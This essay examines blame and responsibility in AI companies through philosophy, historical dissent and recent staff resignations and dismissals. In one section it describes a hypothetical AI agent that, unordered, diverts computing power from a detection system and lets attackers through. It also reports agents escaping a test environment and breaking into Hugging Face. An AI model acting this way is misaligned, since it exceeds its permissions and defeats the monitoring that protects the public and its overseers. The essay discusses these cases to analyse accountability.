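Three weeks after launch, a gang uses the model in long runs to break into an ambulance service's computers, and two people die waiting for help. Investigators discover that the model succeeds in 40% of long runs and that the detection system, which was still unfinished, would have caught the gang within hours. They also learn that the chief executive told staff she wanted "decisions, not doubts" when she introduced the one-page form a year earlier, and that the form has no space for conditions or caveats.

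If any of the five had acted differently, the two patients would probably be alive. But nobody knew both that the longer runs were untested and that the detection system was missing. The tester knew about the runs, and the president knew that the system would be late. Each of them can claim not to have known the fact that made their own act dangerous.

### Where the blame lands

Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, distinguishes four strategies for calling an organisation to account: blaming the organisation itself, its highest-ranking member, every member equally, or each member according to their contribution. Bovens has public bodies in mind, but the same choice arises with companies.

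If the patients' families blame the organisation, they can sue without first working out who knew what, and the company can afford to pay. But its shareholders bear most of the cost, while all five contributors may keep their jobs and the one-page form may stay in use. The official commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 also deliberately avoided blaming individuals. One of its chairs said later that a list of bad actors would have "blown the commission apart". Its report attributed much of the trouble to a "failure of imagination". Thompson objects that nobody can redesign a job to prevent the next failure without knowing which decisions people in that job made and what else they could have done.

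An advantage of blaming by rank is that everyone knows beforehand who will have to answer. The chief executive takes all the blame from outside, then questions the president and the head of security, who question their own staff. This gives her a strong reason to find out what is going on, but it also means that outsiders may never hear about the missing engineers. Sir Thomas Dugdale, Britain's agriculture minister, resigned in 1954 over his officials' handling of farmland at Crichel Down, although an inquiry had concluded that he personally knew nothing of the affair. The economist John Kay recounts that government papers published 30 years later suggested Dugdale was less innocent than he had seemed, and his officials less guilty. By accepting the blame as minister, Dugdale had made it less urgent to find out who was actually at fault.

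If every member of an organisation is equally to blame, the tester who wrote down the gap is as guilty as the team lead who left it out, and so is a receptionist who had no part in the decision. Bovens thinks that blaming all members equally suits only special cases, such as a cabinet or another small body whose members decide together. A board that votes on a release might be another such case.

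Bovens considers blame by contribution morally much better than blame by rank or membership, though it takes the most work. Here the tester would bear little blame and the team lead more, because he dropped a warning he had read. The head of security set a condition and never checked it. The president could have asked what the engineers were working on before she moved them. The chief executive is the hardest to judge. If she designed the form to save time, she is like Bell, who did not ask. If she wanted to be able to claim later that nobody had warned her, she is like Cole. To determine her motive, investigators would need to read what she wrote about the form at the time.

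Anyone assigning responsibility might also have to look at what people did in earlier jobs. Dobel recounts Thompson's example of Abe Beame, the mayor of New York during the city's fiscal crisis in the 1970s. Thompson did not really blame Beame for the painful steps he took as mayor, but held him responsible for a large part of the accounting practices that had led to the crisis, because Beame had previously been the city's controller and budget director.

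Even when blame is divided fairly, it amounts to a few ordinary faults, which seem out of proportion to two deaths. Thompson therefore also asks who had the knowledge and power to repair a faulty process and failed to do so. In the example, this points to the chief executive, whatever her motive for the form. He would also make named people responsible for watching for such faults, so that future investigators know whom to ask.

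### Whether a company itself can be to blame

The company's files contained both facts, but no single employee had put them together. Some philosophers see cases like this as a reason to say that a company can itself deserve blame, as well as owe damages. List and Philip Pettit defended this view in *Group Agency* (2011). In his later chapter, List sets three conditions for holding anyone or anything responsible. It must be able to make moral judgements and act on them, it must have reasonable access to the information these judgements require, and it must be free to choose. A crowd that causes a stampede by accident fails all three, but List thinks a well-organised company can meet them, since it has procedures for weighing options and its board can take a less risky course.

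List's main example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a car ferry that sank off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found very poor safety standards throughout the company that ran it, yet nobody bore legal responsibility in proportion to the harm. List does not conclude from this alone that the company must have been to blame. He writes that moral blame may sometimes fall short of the harm done, even if people dislike that.

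The obvious objection to holding a company responsible is that its executives will hide behind it. List replies that a group's responsibility does not cancel that of its members. Managers can still be to blame for carrying out the group's acts, directors and owners for authorising them, and founders for how they set the group up. Thompson does not object to fining organisations, but he objects to blaming only them, because that implies either that all their members are equally guilty or that none is.

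András Szigeti (2014), in *Are Individualist Accounts of Collective Responsibility Morally Deficient?*, goes further and argues that group blame is unnecessary. He addresses a case that seems to favour List and Pettit. Three professors must decide whether to give a colleague tenure, which requires good research, teaching and service. Each professor thinks she fails just one requirement, but each picks a different one. If they vote on each requirement separately, she passes all three by two votes to one and gets tenure, although every professor thinks she should not. A rival candidate may feel wronged, and it looks as if only the committee as a whole can be at fault.

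Szigeti replies that nobody is at fault, including the committee. Had the professors voted directly on tenure, the candidate could have complained that, for each requirement, a majority thought she met it. Since no voting rule avoids both complaints in every case, he argues, the committee did nothing wrong by using the rule it did. He thinks that if no individual is to blame for a harm, no group is either. Braham and van Hees, in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2009), likewise think that Thompson and Pettit are too quick to find shortfalls in individual responsibility.

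Szigeti's reply is persuasive for tenure decisions but less so for safety decisions. A panel that votes separately on a model's hacking, biological and deception risks could approve a release that every member thinks unsafe. Wrongly approving a release is worse than wrongly delaying one, because the company can reverse a delay but may not be able to reverse a release. A leader who knows this and still chooses to count the votes risk by risk can be blamed for that choice. This supports Szigeti's claim that individuals are at fault, but not his claim that nobody is at fault for the voting rule.

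Pettit worries that if groups could not be responsible, people might form them to do harm without any member being fully to blame. Szigeti answers that people who deliberately arranged this would be individually guilty, much as Cole is. This answer works when investigators can prove the intention. For cases where they cannot, List suggests that the law could require powerful organisations to show, before they may operate, that they have the procedures that make it fair to hold them responsible. A company whose release form removes every caveat would have trouble showing this.

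### When an AI agent does what nobody ordered

In another version of the release, the president does not move any engineers, and the detection system is working on launch day. But eight months earlier she had told an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, to keep the company's paid services running. During a busy weekend, the agent does this by taking computing power away from the detection system. Nobody ordered it to do that and nobody notices, so the gang gets past the detection system.

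In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that when machines learn, there may be nobody to blame for what they do. With one step spelled out that is easy to overlook, the argument runs as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about how it will behave and can control it.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine cannot fully predict or control its behaviour, because the machine's behaviour depends on what it has learned and not only on rules they wrote.
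3. The machine is not a fit target for blame.
4. So when a learning machine causes harm that its makers and operators could not predict or control, nobody is responsible.

The second premise describes current AI agents fairly well. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) notes that when OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment in 2026, no human directed the individual steps. The third premise is also reasonable for now, although List sees no reason in principle why a sophisticated robot could never meet his conditions. If one did, its makers might try to use it to avoid responsibility, as executives can use a company.

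The first premise is the weakest, because we don't usually demand such exact foresight. Someone who lets an aggressive dog run loose in a park cannot predict which child it will bite, but is still to blame for the bite. Under Thompson's standard, executives' responsibility likewise depends on whether they should have expected mistakes of that kind. The president could not have predicted what the agent would do that weekend, but she could have expected an agent with one goal and broad permissions to sacrifice something nobody had told it to protect.

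Sven Nyholm makes a related reply in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018), arguing that such machines usually act in collaboration with people who supervise them and can stop or change them, and that responsibility lies with these people. Leaders may not have chosen what an agent did, but they chose to deploy it and decided what it could access, who would watch it and how quickly someone could shut it off. Rosenbacke and colleagues make the point more strongly, arguing that people give control away to AI, one delegation at a time, rather than losing it. They also observe that agents go on carrying out instructions after the person who gave them has moved on. If the president had left the company in the meantime, her successor would have had a duty to find out which instructions were still running.

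This reply closes much of the gap, but it depends on leaders being able to supervise in practice. A person supervising an agent that takes thousands of actions an hour may have little real control over it. Blaming that supervisor for each mistake would be like blaming Ames for her staff's lies. It would be fairer to blame the leader who put one person in charge of so many actions, if she knew or should have known that nobody could check them.

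An agent may still do harm of a kind nobody had reason to expect, even when leaders have tested it thoroughly, limited what it can reach and watched it closely. Then there may be no one to blame, as in List's stampede. The victims could still have a claim on the company because, as Szigeti argues, people can owe redress for harm that was not their fault.

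## Conscience, dissent and resignation

Investigators and courts assign blame after people are harmed, but before a release only the people involved can prevent that harm. The tester who noted on page 31 that she had not tried longer runs did what her job required, but she could also have pressed the head of security to read that page, gone to the chief executive, told a regulator or resigned. Staff at AI companies have tried most of these steps in recent years, as scientists who worked on the atomic bomb did, with very uneven results.

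### Knowing, acting and refusing

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conscience* distinguishes several meanings of the word. One is a kind of knowledge, a sense of what is right or wrong in a given case. Rousseau thought this sense was inborn and reliable, and wrote that reason often deceives us but conscience never does. Hobbes and Montaigne thought it was mere opinion, which people absorb from those around them. Thomas Aquinas's account is more useful to someone running a company. He held that conscience applies a general principle to the facts of a case, and can do so wrongly even when the principle is sound. An executive may sincerely believe that nobody should expose strangers to grave danger, and still approve a dangerous model with a clear conscience because she relied on a summary that described the tests as successful. She would have needed to read the full test report to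 avoid this mistake, and stronger scruples would not have helped.

Conscience is also a motive, because people feel guilty when they act against their principles, and the prospect of guilt can hold them back. The ethicist James Childress described this motive as partly the wish to avoid a self-imposed penalty. Other motives often outweigh it. The Northeast Herald reported that Sharma's letter on leaving Anthropic dwelt on how hard it is to let values guide actions.

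People also appeal to conscience when they ask to be free to refuse. A doctor who will not perform abortions usually wants to avoid doing what she believes is wrong herself, and does not try to stop her colleagues. Childress observed that people who make this appeal have usually given up trying to persuade others. In the 1680s, Pierre Bayle defended their freedom on grounds of humility, arguing that the majority may be mistaken and so should not force others to act against their beliefs.

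This freedom suits an engineer who asks to move off a weapons contract, because her company can respect her conscience by giving the work to someone else and still build the weapon. It is a poor fit for a chief executive. She has authority over the whole project, so declining to take part personally is not enough. And if she goes ahead because she believes it is right, other people bear the risk. Bayle's humility then weakens her claim to this freedom, since she may be the one who is mistaken.

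### Sincere and wrong

An appeal to conscience is evidence of sincerity and little else. *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1974), draws this point from an episode in Mark Twain's novel. Huck has helped his friend Jim to escape from slavery. As they near the place where Jim will be free, Huck's conscience torments him. Everyone he knows regards slaves as property, so he believes he is robbing Jim's owner, who never harmed him. He sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in, but when two slave hunters ask whether the man on his raft is black or white, he cannot do it and says "white". All his reasons favour betrayal, and he thinks himself weak and wicked for acting out of sympathy instead.

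Bennett compares Huckleberry Finn with Heinrich Himmler, who commanded the Nazi concentration camps. Bennett argues that Himmler also had a morality, because he acted on principles he sincerely accepted, however vile they were. Himmler praised his men for carrying out mass murder while remaining "decent fellows". When his physician protested at the suffering, Himmler replied that it would be a great burden for him to bear. He felt sympathy and suffered nausea and stomach convulsions, but he continued the killing.

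Bennett advises people to keep their principles open to revision under pressure from their sympathies. He gives the example of the poet Wilfred Owen, whose experience of the First World War turned him from an enthusiastic soldier into a virtual pacifist. Bennett does not advise people to drop their principles and follow their feelings, as Huck resolves to do. Principles guide people when sympathy fails them, and people sometimes ought to act against their sympathy, as when a mother hands a screaming child to the doctor.

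Himmler's case is extreme, but it shows that a leader's distress over a decision is no evidence that the decision is right. Amodei's discomfort with his own power may be genuine, but outsiders cannot tell from it whether he uses that power well. Bennett's remedy also works poorly at a distance. Owen wrote about watching a man choke on gas, whereas the head of an AI company may never meet anyone her model harms or the patients she hopes it will cure, so sympathy gives her little guidance about either. Leaders could supply the missing feeling by deliberately imagining disasters, as Jonas advises, or by meeting the families of the two people who died waiting for an ambulance.

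### Good intentions and foreseeable results

In *Politics as a Vocation*, a lecture to students in Munich in January 1919, Max Weber distinguished an ethic of conviction from an ethic of responsibility, a contrast that bears directly on people in charge. People who follow the first do what is right in itself and leave the outcome to God or to others. If a union leader of this kind calls a strike on principle and provokes a crackdown that sets the workers back for years, he blames the employers or human stupidity. People who follow an ethic of responsibility answer for the foreseeable results of their actions. They cannot excuse themselves by pointing to other people's faults, because those faults were foreseeable too.

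Suppose a board orders its chief executive to release an AI model before the company has finished testing whether it could help someone develop biological weapons. If she follows an ethic of conviction, she refuses, and resigns if the board insists. Under an ethic of responsibility, she first considers what would happen if she resigned. If her deputy would release the model that afternoon, she might protect more people by staying, limiting the release to vetted customers and completing the testing that week.

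A company head should mostly follow the ethic of responsibility. She accepted a post whose decisions affect strangers, and they have more reason to care about what happens to them than about her motives. One weakness of this ethic is that the person making the decision also predicts its consequences. She can nearly always predict that something worse will happen if she steps back, and nobody can check a prediction about events that never happened. Compliance with a fixed rule, such as finishing a specified test before every release, is easier to check.

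Weber thought that the ethic of conviction and the ethic of responsibility complete each other in a politician. He admired people who seriously weigh the consequences and, at some point, still say "Here I stand, I can do no other", words traditionally attributed to Luther. For a company head, this suggests answering for results in general while deciding beforehand on a few things she would refuse to do. She would do well to tell the board about them before she takes the job, when nobody yet has money at stake in a particular launch.

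### Exit, voice and loyalty

Weber leaves open how a person without final authority can make a refusal effective. The economist Albert Hirschman took up a version of this problem in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When an organisation gets worse, its customers or members can leave ("exit") or stay and complain ("voice"). Managers can learn from departures that something is wrong, but not what it is. People who complain can explain the problem, but this takes effort and managers can ignore them.

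Economists had tended to trust in exit. Hirschman began to doubt it because Nigeria's railways stayed bad despite competition from lorries. He concluded that the lorries had made matters worse by drawing away the customers who cared most about good service and would have complained loudest. The lost revenue put little pressure on the railway, because the state covered its losses.

Safety researchers can easily leave a frontier AI company because rivals are eager to hire them, and those who go are often the people most likely to object to the next release. If the company still has plenty of investors and job applicants, a chief executive who hears fewer objections after they leave may conclude that the problems have gone away.

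The option of exit can also strengthen voice, because managers pay more attention to people who could leave and would be difficult to replace. Hirschman thought that voice worked best when members could leave but were reluctant to, and he called this reluctance loyalty. Loyal members argue for longer before they leave, so when they threaten to go, managers have more reason to believe that something is seriously wrong.

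Hirschman also described how loyalty can trap people when leaving an organisation would not spare them the harm it causes. American officials who opposed the Vietnam War told themselves that they had to stay in government to prevent something worse, and that reason seemed more compelling as the war got worse. Their colleagues learned to expect their objections and discount them. Safety researchers face the same trap, since they will have to live with whatever their company builds whether or not they work there. Hirschman thought one way out was to resign and keep up their opposition from outside.

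### The scientists who built the bomb

Physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, tried both exit and voice. Polish-born Joseph Rotblat joined the laboratory at Los Alamos in early 1944 because he feared that Germany would get a bomb first. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he recalled hearing General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say over dinner that March that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Late that year Rotblat learned that the Germans had given up their own attempt. He no longer had a reason to be there, so he asked to leave. Security officers confronted him with a file that accused him of planning to spy for the Soviets. He showed that much of it was false, but he had to agree not to tell his colleagues his real reasons for leaving. When he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve, they had heard only that he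 was worried about his wife, who was stuck in Poland.

Historians usually describe Rotblat as the only scientist who left the Manhattan Project on grounds of conscience. His exit changed nothing at Los Alamos, partly because his colleagues did not know why he had left. By his own account, some shared his doubts but wanted to see whether the bomb would work before they raised questions. Others thought it would save American lives in the war against Japan, or feared for their careers.

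Some scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory raised objections while staying on the project. James Franck, a Nobel laureate who had fled Nazi Germany, had joined on condition that he could put his views on the bomb's use to someone at the top of government. In June 1945 he chaired the committee of seven scientists that wrote what became known as the Franck Report. The Franck Report warned that other countries would soon build their own bombs, and that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for international control. It proposed that the United States first demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of other nations. Franck took the report to Washington but did not get to meet Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, and historians doubt that Stimson ever read it. Within days a panel of four senior project scientists, including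 Robert Oppenheimer, advised that they could propose no technical demonstration likely to end the war.

Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee, had helped to start the American project in 1939 by drafting Albert Einstein's letter of warning to President Roosevelt. In July 1945 he organised a petition. In the final version, 70 scientists asked President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had learned the surrender terms in detail and refused to surrender. They sent it through official channels. Groves held on to it until 1 August, and Truman does not appear to have seen it before the attack on Hiroshima five days later.

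Not every scientist at the laboratory agreed with the petitioners. When the laboratory's director polled 150 Chicago scientists that month, 46% chose a "military demonstration in Japan" followed by a new chance to surrender, and some of them may have meant an attack on a city.

Neither leaving nor arguing changed how the United States used the bomb. Rotblat could leave but could not voice his objections. Franck and Szilard had to send their arguments through superiors who disagreed and could delay the papers. The Chicago laboratory had also finished most of its work by then, so its scientists had little work left to withhold.

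Dissent and resignation both achieved more after the war, when scientists could speak in public. The Chicago group and its allies campaigned against a bill that would have given military officers a large role in running atomic energy, and in 1946 Congress gave control to a civilian commission instead. Rotblat helped to found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from East and West began meeting in 1957 to discuss arms control in private. He and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Supporters credit the meetings with helping to prepare the test ban treaty of 1963, though the size of the meetings' contribution is uncertain.

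### Leaving and staying at AI companies

Some AI researchers have signed away their right to speak, although they do not work under wartime secrecy. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling AI systems more capable than people, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). He soon joined Anthropic. The same month, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI was asking departing staff to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and that he had not known about the provision but should have. By that account, he resembles Bell, the executive who never asked. Vox then published company documents, bearing Altman's signature, that gave OpenAI broad power over former employees' shares.

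These agreements are the clearest example of dissent leading to change. OpenAI dropped the clauses and released former employees from them, except where a clause bound both sides, according to AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers. Anthropic also removed such terms from its standard agreements. The demand was narrow, the documents were public and the companies lost little by giving way.

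Leike's complaint about priorities was harder to satisfy. By August 2024 about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left. Daniel Kokotajlo, who was among them, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on colleagues trying to publish research on the risks of advanced AI, and of the growing influence of communications and lobbying staff over what could be published. This fits Hirschman's account of the railways, in which departures weaken voice among those who remain, but the order of events is uncertain. Kokotajlo had been worried about the company's culture since before the board upheaval of November 2023, so people may have left because voice had already failed.

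In September 2026 two researchers at Anthropic gave much the same warning about AI, but only one resigned. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and four months at Anthropic making models more capable, quit and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He also called on other staff to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), stayed but wrote publicly that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligent system and was not clearly on track to have one, as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported.

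Coxon's warning is more credible because resigning cost him money. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, though he kept his shares in OpenAI, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he feared that pressure to race would force it to do so later. His resignation is therefore good evidence of what an informed insider feared, but weak evidence of misconduct. Hubinger's statement makes it harder to dismiss Coxon as disgruntled, since Hubinger had good reason to protect his employer's reputation. His 10% estimate is still a personal judgement that no record of past cases could confirm.

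Coxon plainly wanted results as well as a clear conscience, so it would be too simple to call him a man of conviction and Hubinger a man of responsibility. *AISN #81*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, reports that Coxon's post drew more than 115 million views and that public attention to AI risk surged (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Within days Amodei wrote that the industry must slow the pace at which it improves its models, and promised outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Altman agreed and made the same promise, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recount. It is hard to tell how much of this Coxon caused, because OpenAI's agents had already broken into Hugging Face. Also, two days before Coxon's post, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had written that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer.

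Others who left had also tried arguing first. New York Magazine interviewed eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A Chinese commentary on the interviews, *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026), reports staff complaints that leaders listened attentively and promised change but did not act. One of the eight did not want to take part, so he planned to resign and tell people roughly why, but had no idea what to do after that. David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, left that autumn and argued in The Atlantic that AI companies should run like nuclear plants, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026).

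### Open letters and dismissals

Companies can attribute one resignation to temperament more easily than they can a statement signed by a thousand employees. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. They argued that each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, as Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

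A statement that the chief executive signs is hardly dissent. This one contained no requests to the companies themselves, and leaders such as Amodei already had the authority to slow their own company's work. They would answer that rivals would then overtake them. The statement did show how many insiders shared the worry, but 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, almost a quarter, kept their names off the public list even though senior people had signed openly. A copy of the list is saved under the title *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026).

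The government was hard to persuade. In September the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States could not pause because China would not.

Earlier in 2026, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their employers to resist pressure from the US military to loosen restrictions on how it could use the companies' systems, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Both companies were reportedly negotiating over an arrangement that Anthropic had rejected. The letter was closer to what Hirschman called voice, because the signatories were asking their own leaders to turn down business.

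Individuals who criticise their employer in public take a personal risk. In October 2025 a small policy group accused OpenAI of using its legal battle with Elon Musk to intimidate critics. Joshua Achiam, the company's head of mission alignment, posted that "this doesn't seem great" and that saying so was possibly a risk to his whole career (Fortune, 2025).

A year later OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three members of its safety staff. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation into the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, an outside organisation that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident. OpenAI said that all three had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. The company gave no details, and did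 not connect the dismissals with METR or the break-in.

The three give a different account. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports Korbak's claim that OpenAI told him, only orally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job". Wang says the company's reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She says she had been given access for recruiting, had asked for its removal when she no longer needed it, and reported her mistake within minutes of clicking on a sensitive message.

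On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the committees that oversee safety at OpenAI. They denied leaking to the press and said the company was still writing the rules on working with outsiders during the investigation. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, to avoid changes that make its models harder to monitor, and to set out clearly how staff may work with external safety groups.

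Outsiders cannot tell who is right while OpenAI keeps its specific reasons private, which it may be doing to protect confidential information or the privacy of the people concerned. But the dismissals' effect on remaining staff depends mostly on what those staff believe. If they do not know which act got their colleagues dismissed, they are likely to avoid anything that might have been the reason. OpenAI could reduce their fear by granting the letter's last request, even if all three dismissals were justified.

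### What exposing wrongdoing costs

Evidence from older industries suggests that such fears are reasonable. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) examined who had brought to light 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They credited employees with 17% of detections, journalists and industry regulators with 13% each, auditors with 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission with 7%.

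In 82% of the cases where the researchers could name the employee who reported the fraud, that employee lost their job, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. Many had to move to another industry, and often another town. The sample contains only frauds that became public, so we cannot tell from it how many people noticed something and stayed silent.

Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to expose fraud. In health care, American law often lets people who expose fraud against the government keep part of the money it recovers. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care differs in other ways too, but the gap is large.

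AI staff have fewer advantages. Someone who exposes fraud can point to false accounts and to a law against them. A researcher who thinks a model is too dangerous may have only a forecast, and the company may have broken no law. If the company then dismisses the researcher, the two sides can give different reasons. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, says the company told him that a memo about its security was the reason he was fired rather than only warned, according to Mowshowitz in *OpenAI #8*. OpenAI has denied that his concerns led to his departure. In a lawsuit reported in Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026), former xAI engineer Devin Kim alleges that the company fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was to present safety problems to its leaders.

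### What California's law protects

In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter calling for protection from retaliation when they raise concerns about AI, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. California granted some of that protection in SB 53, which also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. The law took effect in January 2026, too late to cover the dismissal that Kim alleges.

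SB 53 forbids frontier model developers from punishing or silencing a "covered employee" who makes a protected report. A report qualifies if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken SB 53. The employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them or a colleague with power to investigate. Once an employee shows that the report contributed to a reprisal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

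Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates, and tell officers and directors about reports at least quarterly, except any who are accused. These quarterly briefings may matter more to leaders than the ban on reprisals, because directors who receive them will find it hard to claim later that they weren't told.

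The law covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. This excludes many people who might have something to report, including contractors, outside advisers, directors who are not employees, and most engineers. An older California law protects employees more widely when they report a breach of the law, but it does not help someone whose company is doing something dangerous but legal.

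The threshold for danger is also high. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The tester in the ambulance example would probably be a covered employee, but two deaths are far below that threshold. She would need reasonable cause to expect a much larger disaster, or to think that her company had violated SB 53, for example by not following its published safety framework.

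SB 53 does not protect disclosures to journalists, the public or private evaluators. It would not have protected Coxon, both because he worked on making models more capable and because he took his warning to the public. Korbak might well have been a covered employee because he worked on safety, but the law does not protect disclosures to METR.

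## How pay, career and routine affect judgement

Laws that protect people who speak up help only those who already know that something is wrong. Many people who approve a dangerous decision never realise that anything is wrong. They work in organisations that reward them for getting things done, and they lose sight of the ethical question or find an answer that lets them carry on. Leaders in AI also stand to gain or lose a great deal of money depending on their answer.

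### How an ethical question fades

Dunn, a hypothetical chief executive, once refused to release a model because her testers had not finished checking whether it could break into computers. Three years later she approves a more capable model with five safety tests incomplete. She is no greedier than she was, and she would say that her principles have not changed.

Tenbrunsel and Messick (2004), in *Ethical Fading*, argued that people can deceive themselves until they no longer see the ethical side of a decision and it looks like an ordinary business choice. They named four things that make this easier, and all four could have affected Dunn.

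Euphemism can distort judgement. Dunn's staff began to call missing tests "post-launch evaluations", which made them sound planned. Standards can also slip in small steps. Dunn released one model with a single test outstanding, and her staff finished it the next day and found no problems. She released the next model with two outstanding. Each time, she compared the release with the previous one instead of her original rule. Sociologists call this normalisation of deviance when it happens across a whole organisation.

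People also overlook their own part in causing harm. After criminals misused one of the models, Dunn blamed the criminals and their victims' weak security, but not her own approval of the model. Finally, people judge their decisions by what they believe about themselves. Dunn remembers that she once stopped a launch, so it does not occur to her that a release she approves could be reckless.

Max Bazerman and Ann Tenbrunsel write in *Stumbling Into Bad Behavior* that people who are busy with quarterly earnings or sales quotas may do things they would condemn if they noticed what they were doing. *Bounded Ethicality and Ethical Fading in Negotiations* (Rees, Tenbrunsel and Bazerman, 2019) applies the idea to negotiators.

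Penalties can make the problem worse. In an experiment described in *Stumbling Into Bad Behavior*, participants who faced a modest fine for breaking an agreement cheated more than those who faced none. Bazerman and Tenbrunsel explain that the fine made people see the choice as a financial decision rather than an ethical dilemma. California's fine of up to $1 million for violating a safety framework could have this effect on an executive who expects $100 million from an early release. However, the experiment tested only modest fines, and a penalty larger than the profit should deter even someone who thinks only about money.

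### Excuses for harm that people do notice

Suppose a tester tells Dunn to her face that the release could get people killed. She can no longer overlook the question, but she can still answer it too easily. The psychologist Albert Bandura called this moral disengagement. He argued in *Selective Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency* (2002) that self-reproach restrains people only when something activates it, and that they have many ways to keep it switched off. This is how people in all walks of life can do harm and still think well of themselves, according to *Moral disengagement*, a page on his website. Dunn could use any of them:

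- She can redescribe the act. The model will help hospitals to defend themselves, other companies test even less, and her staff have only "deferred" the tests.
- She can shrink her own part in it. The board wanted this launch date, and every department signed the form.
- She can play down the harm, since nobody has died because of the earlier models.
- She can blame the victims for leaving their computers unprotected, or think of them only as a number in an incident report.

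Some statements that fit Bandura's list may be true. The model might help hospitals, and an executive who says so may have weighed the matter honestly, so calling a justification "disengagement" does not refute it. Outsiders have to check the claim itself, for example by asking which hospitals have used the model for defence and what they found. They can also look at the timing, since a benefit that Dunn first mentioned after the tests fell behind schedule deserves more suspicion than one she had been measuring for a year.

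Fading and disengagement also need different remedies. For someone who has stopped noticing possible harm, a checklist with a question about who could be hurt may be enough. Someone who has an excuse ready will fill in the checklist and go ahead, so the decision needs a second person who does not share their reasons for wanting the launch.

### Details go down and credit comes up

Dunn would need fewer excuses if she never heard about the missing tests. The sociologist Robert Jackall studied American corporate managers in the 1980s and found, in *Moral mazes* (1988), that they pushed details down the hierarchy and pulled credit up. This spared superiors what he called "guilty knowledge". A boss would ask a subordinate for his best thinking on a problem, then keep telling him he could do better until he had worked out every detail of the solution the boss had wanted from the start. The boss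 never had to learn exactly how it would hurt other people. Cole told her deputies to keep bad results away from her, which left an order for investigators to find, but Jackall's managers could avoid such knowledge without giving one.

It was harder to predict who would be blamed for a failure than who would get credit for a success. When an industrial process failed at a loss of about $50 million, the researchers who had made it work on a small scale blamed the engineers for carrying it out badly, and the engineers blamed the researchers for a bad idea. Jackall (2009) points out in *Moral Mazes Redux* that few organisations keep track of who made which mistake, so managers who are promoted quickly enough can "outrun their mistakes". A manager who saves money by neglecting maintenance gets credit for this year's profit, and a successor has to deal with the resulting breakdown.

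Jackall told other managers about an accountant he called Brady, who had discovered that his chief executive was manipulating the company's figures. The managers saw no moral issue in the case. They thought Brady had broken the rules of corporate life, under which people drop whatever their boss wants dropped and do not go around the boss. They also said that plenty of other executives had known and done nothing, and that nothing Brady did would have made a difference. One former vice-president told Jackall that what is right in a corporation is "what the guy above you wants from you".

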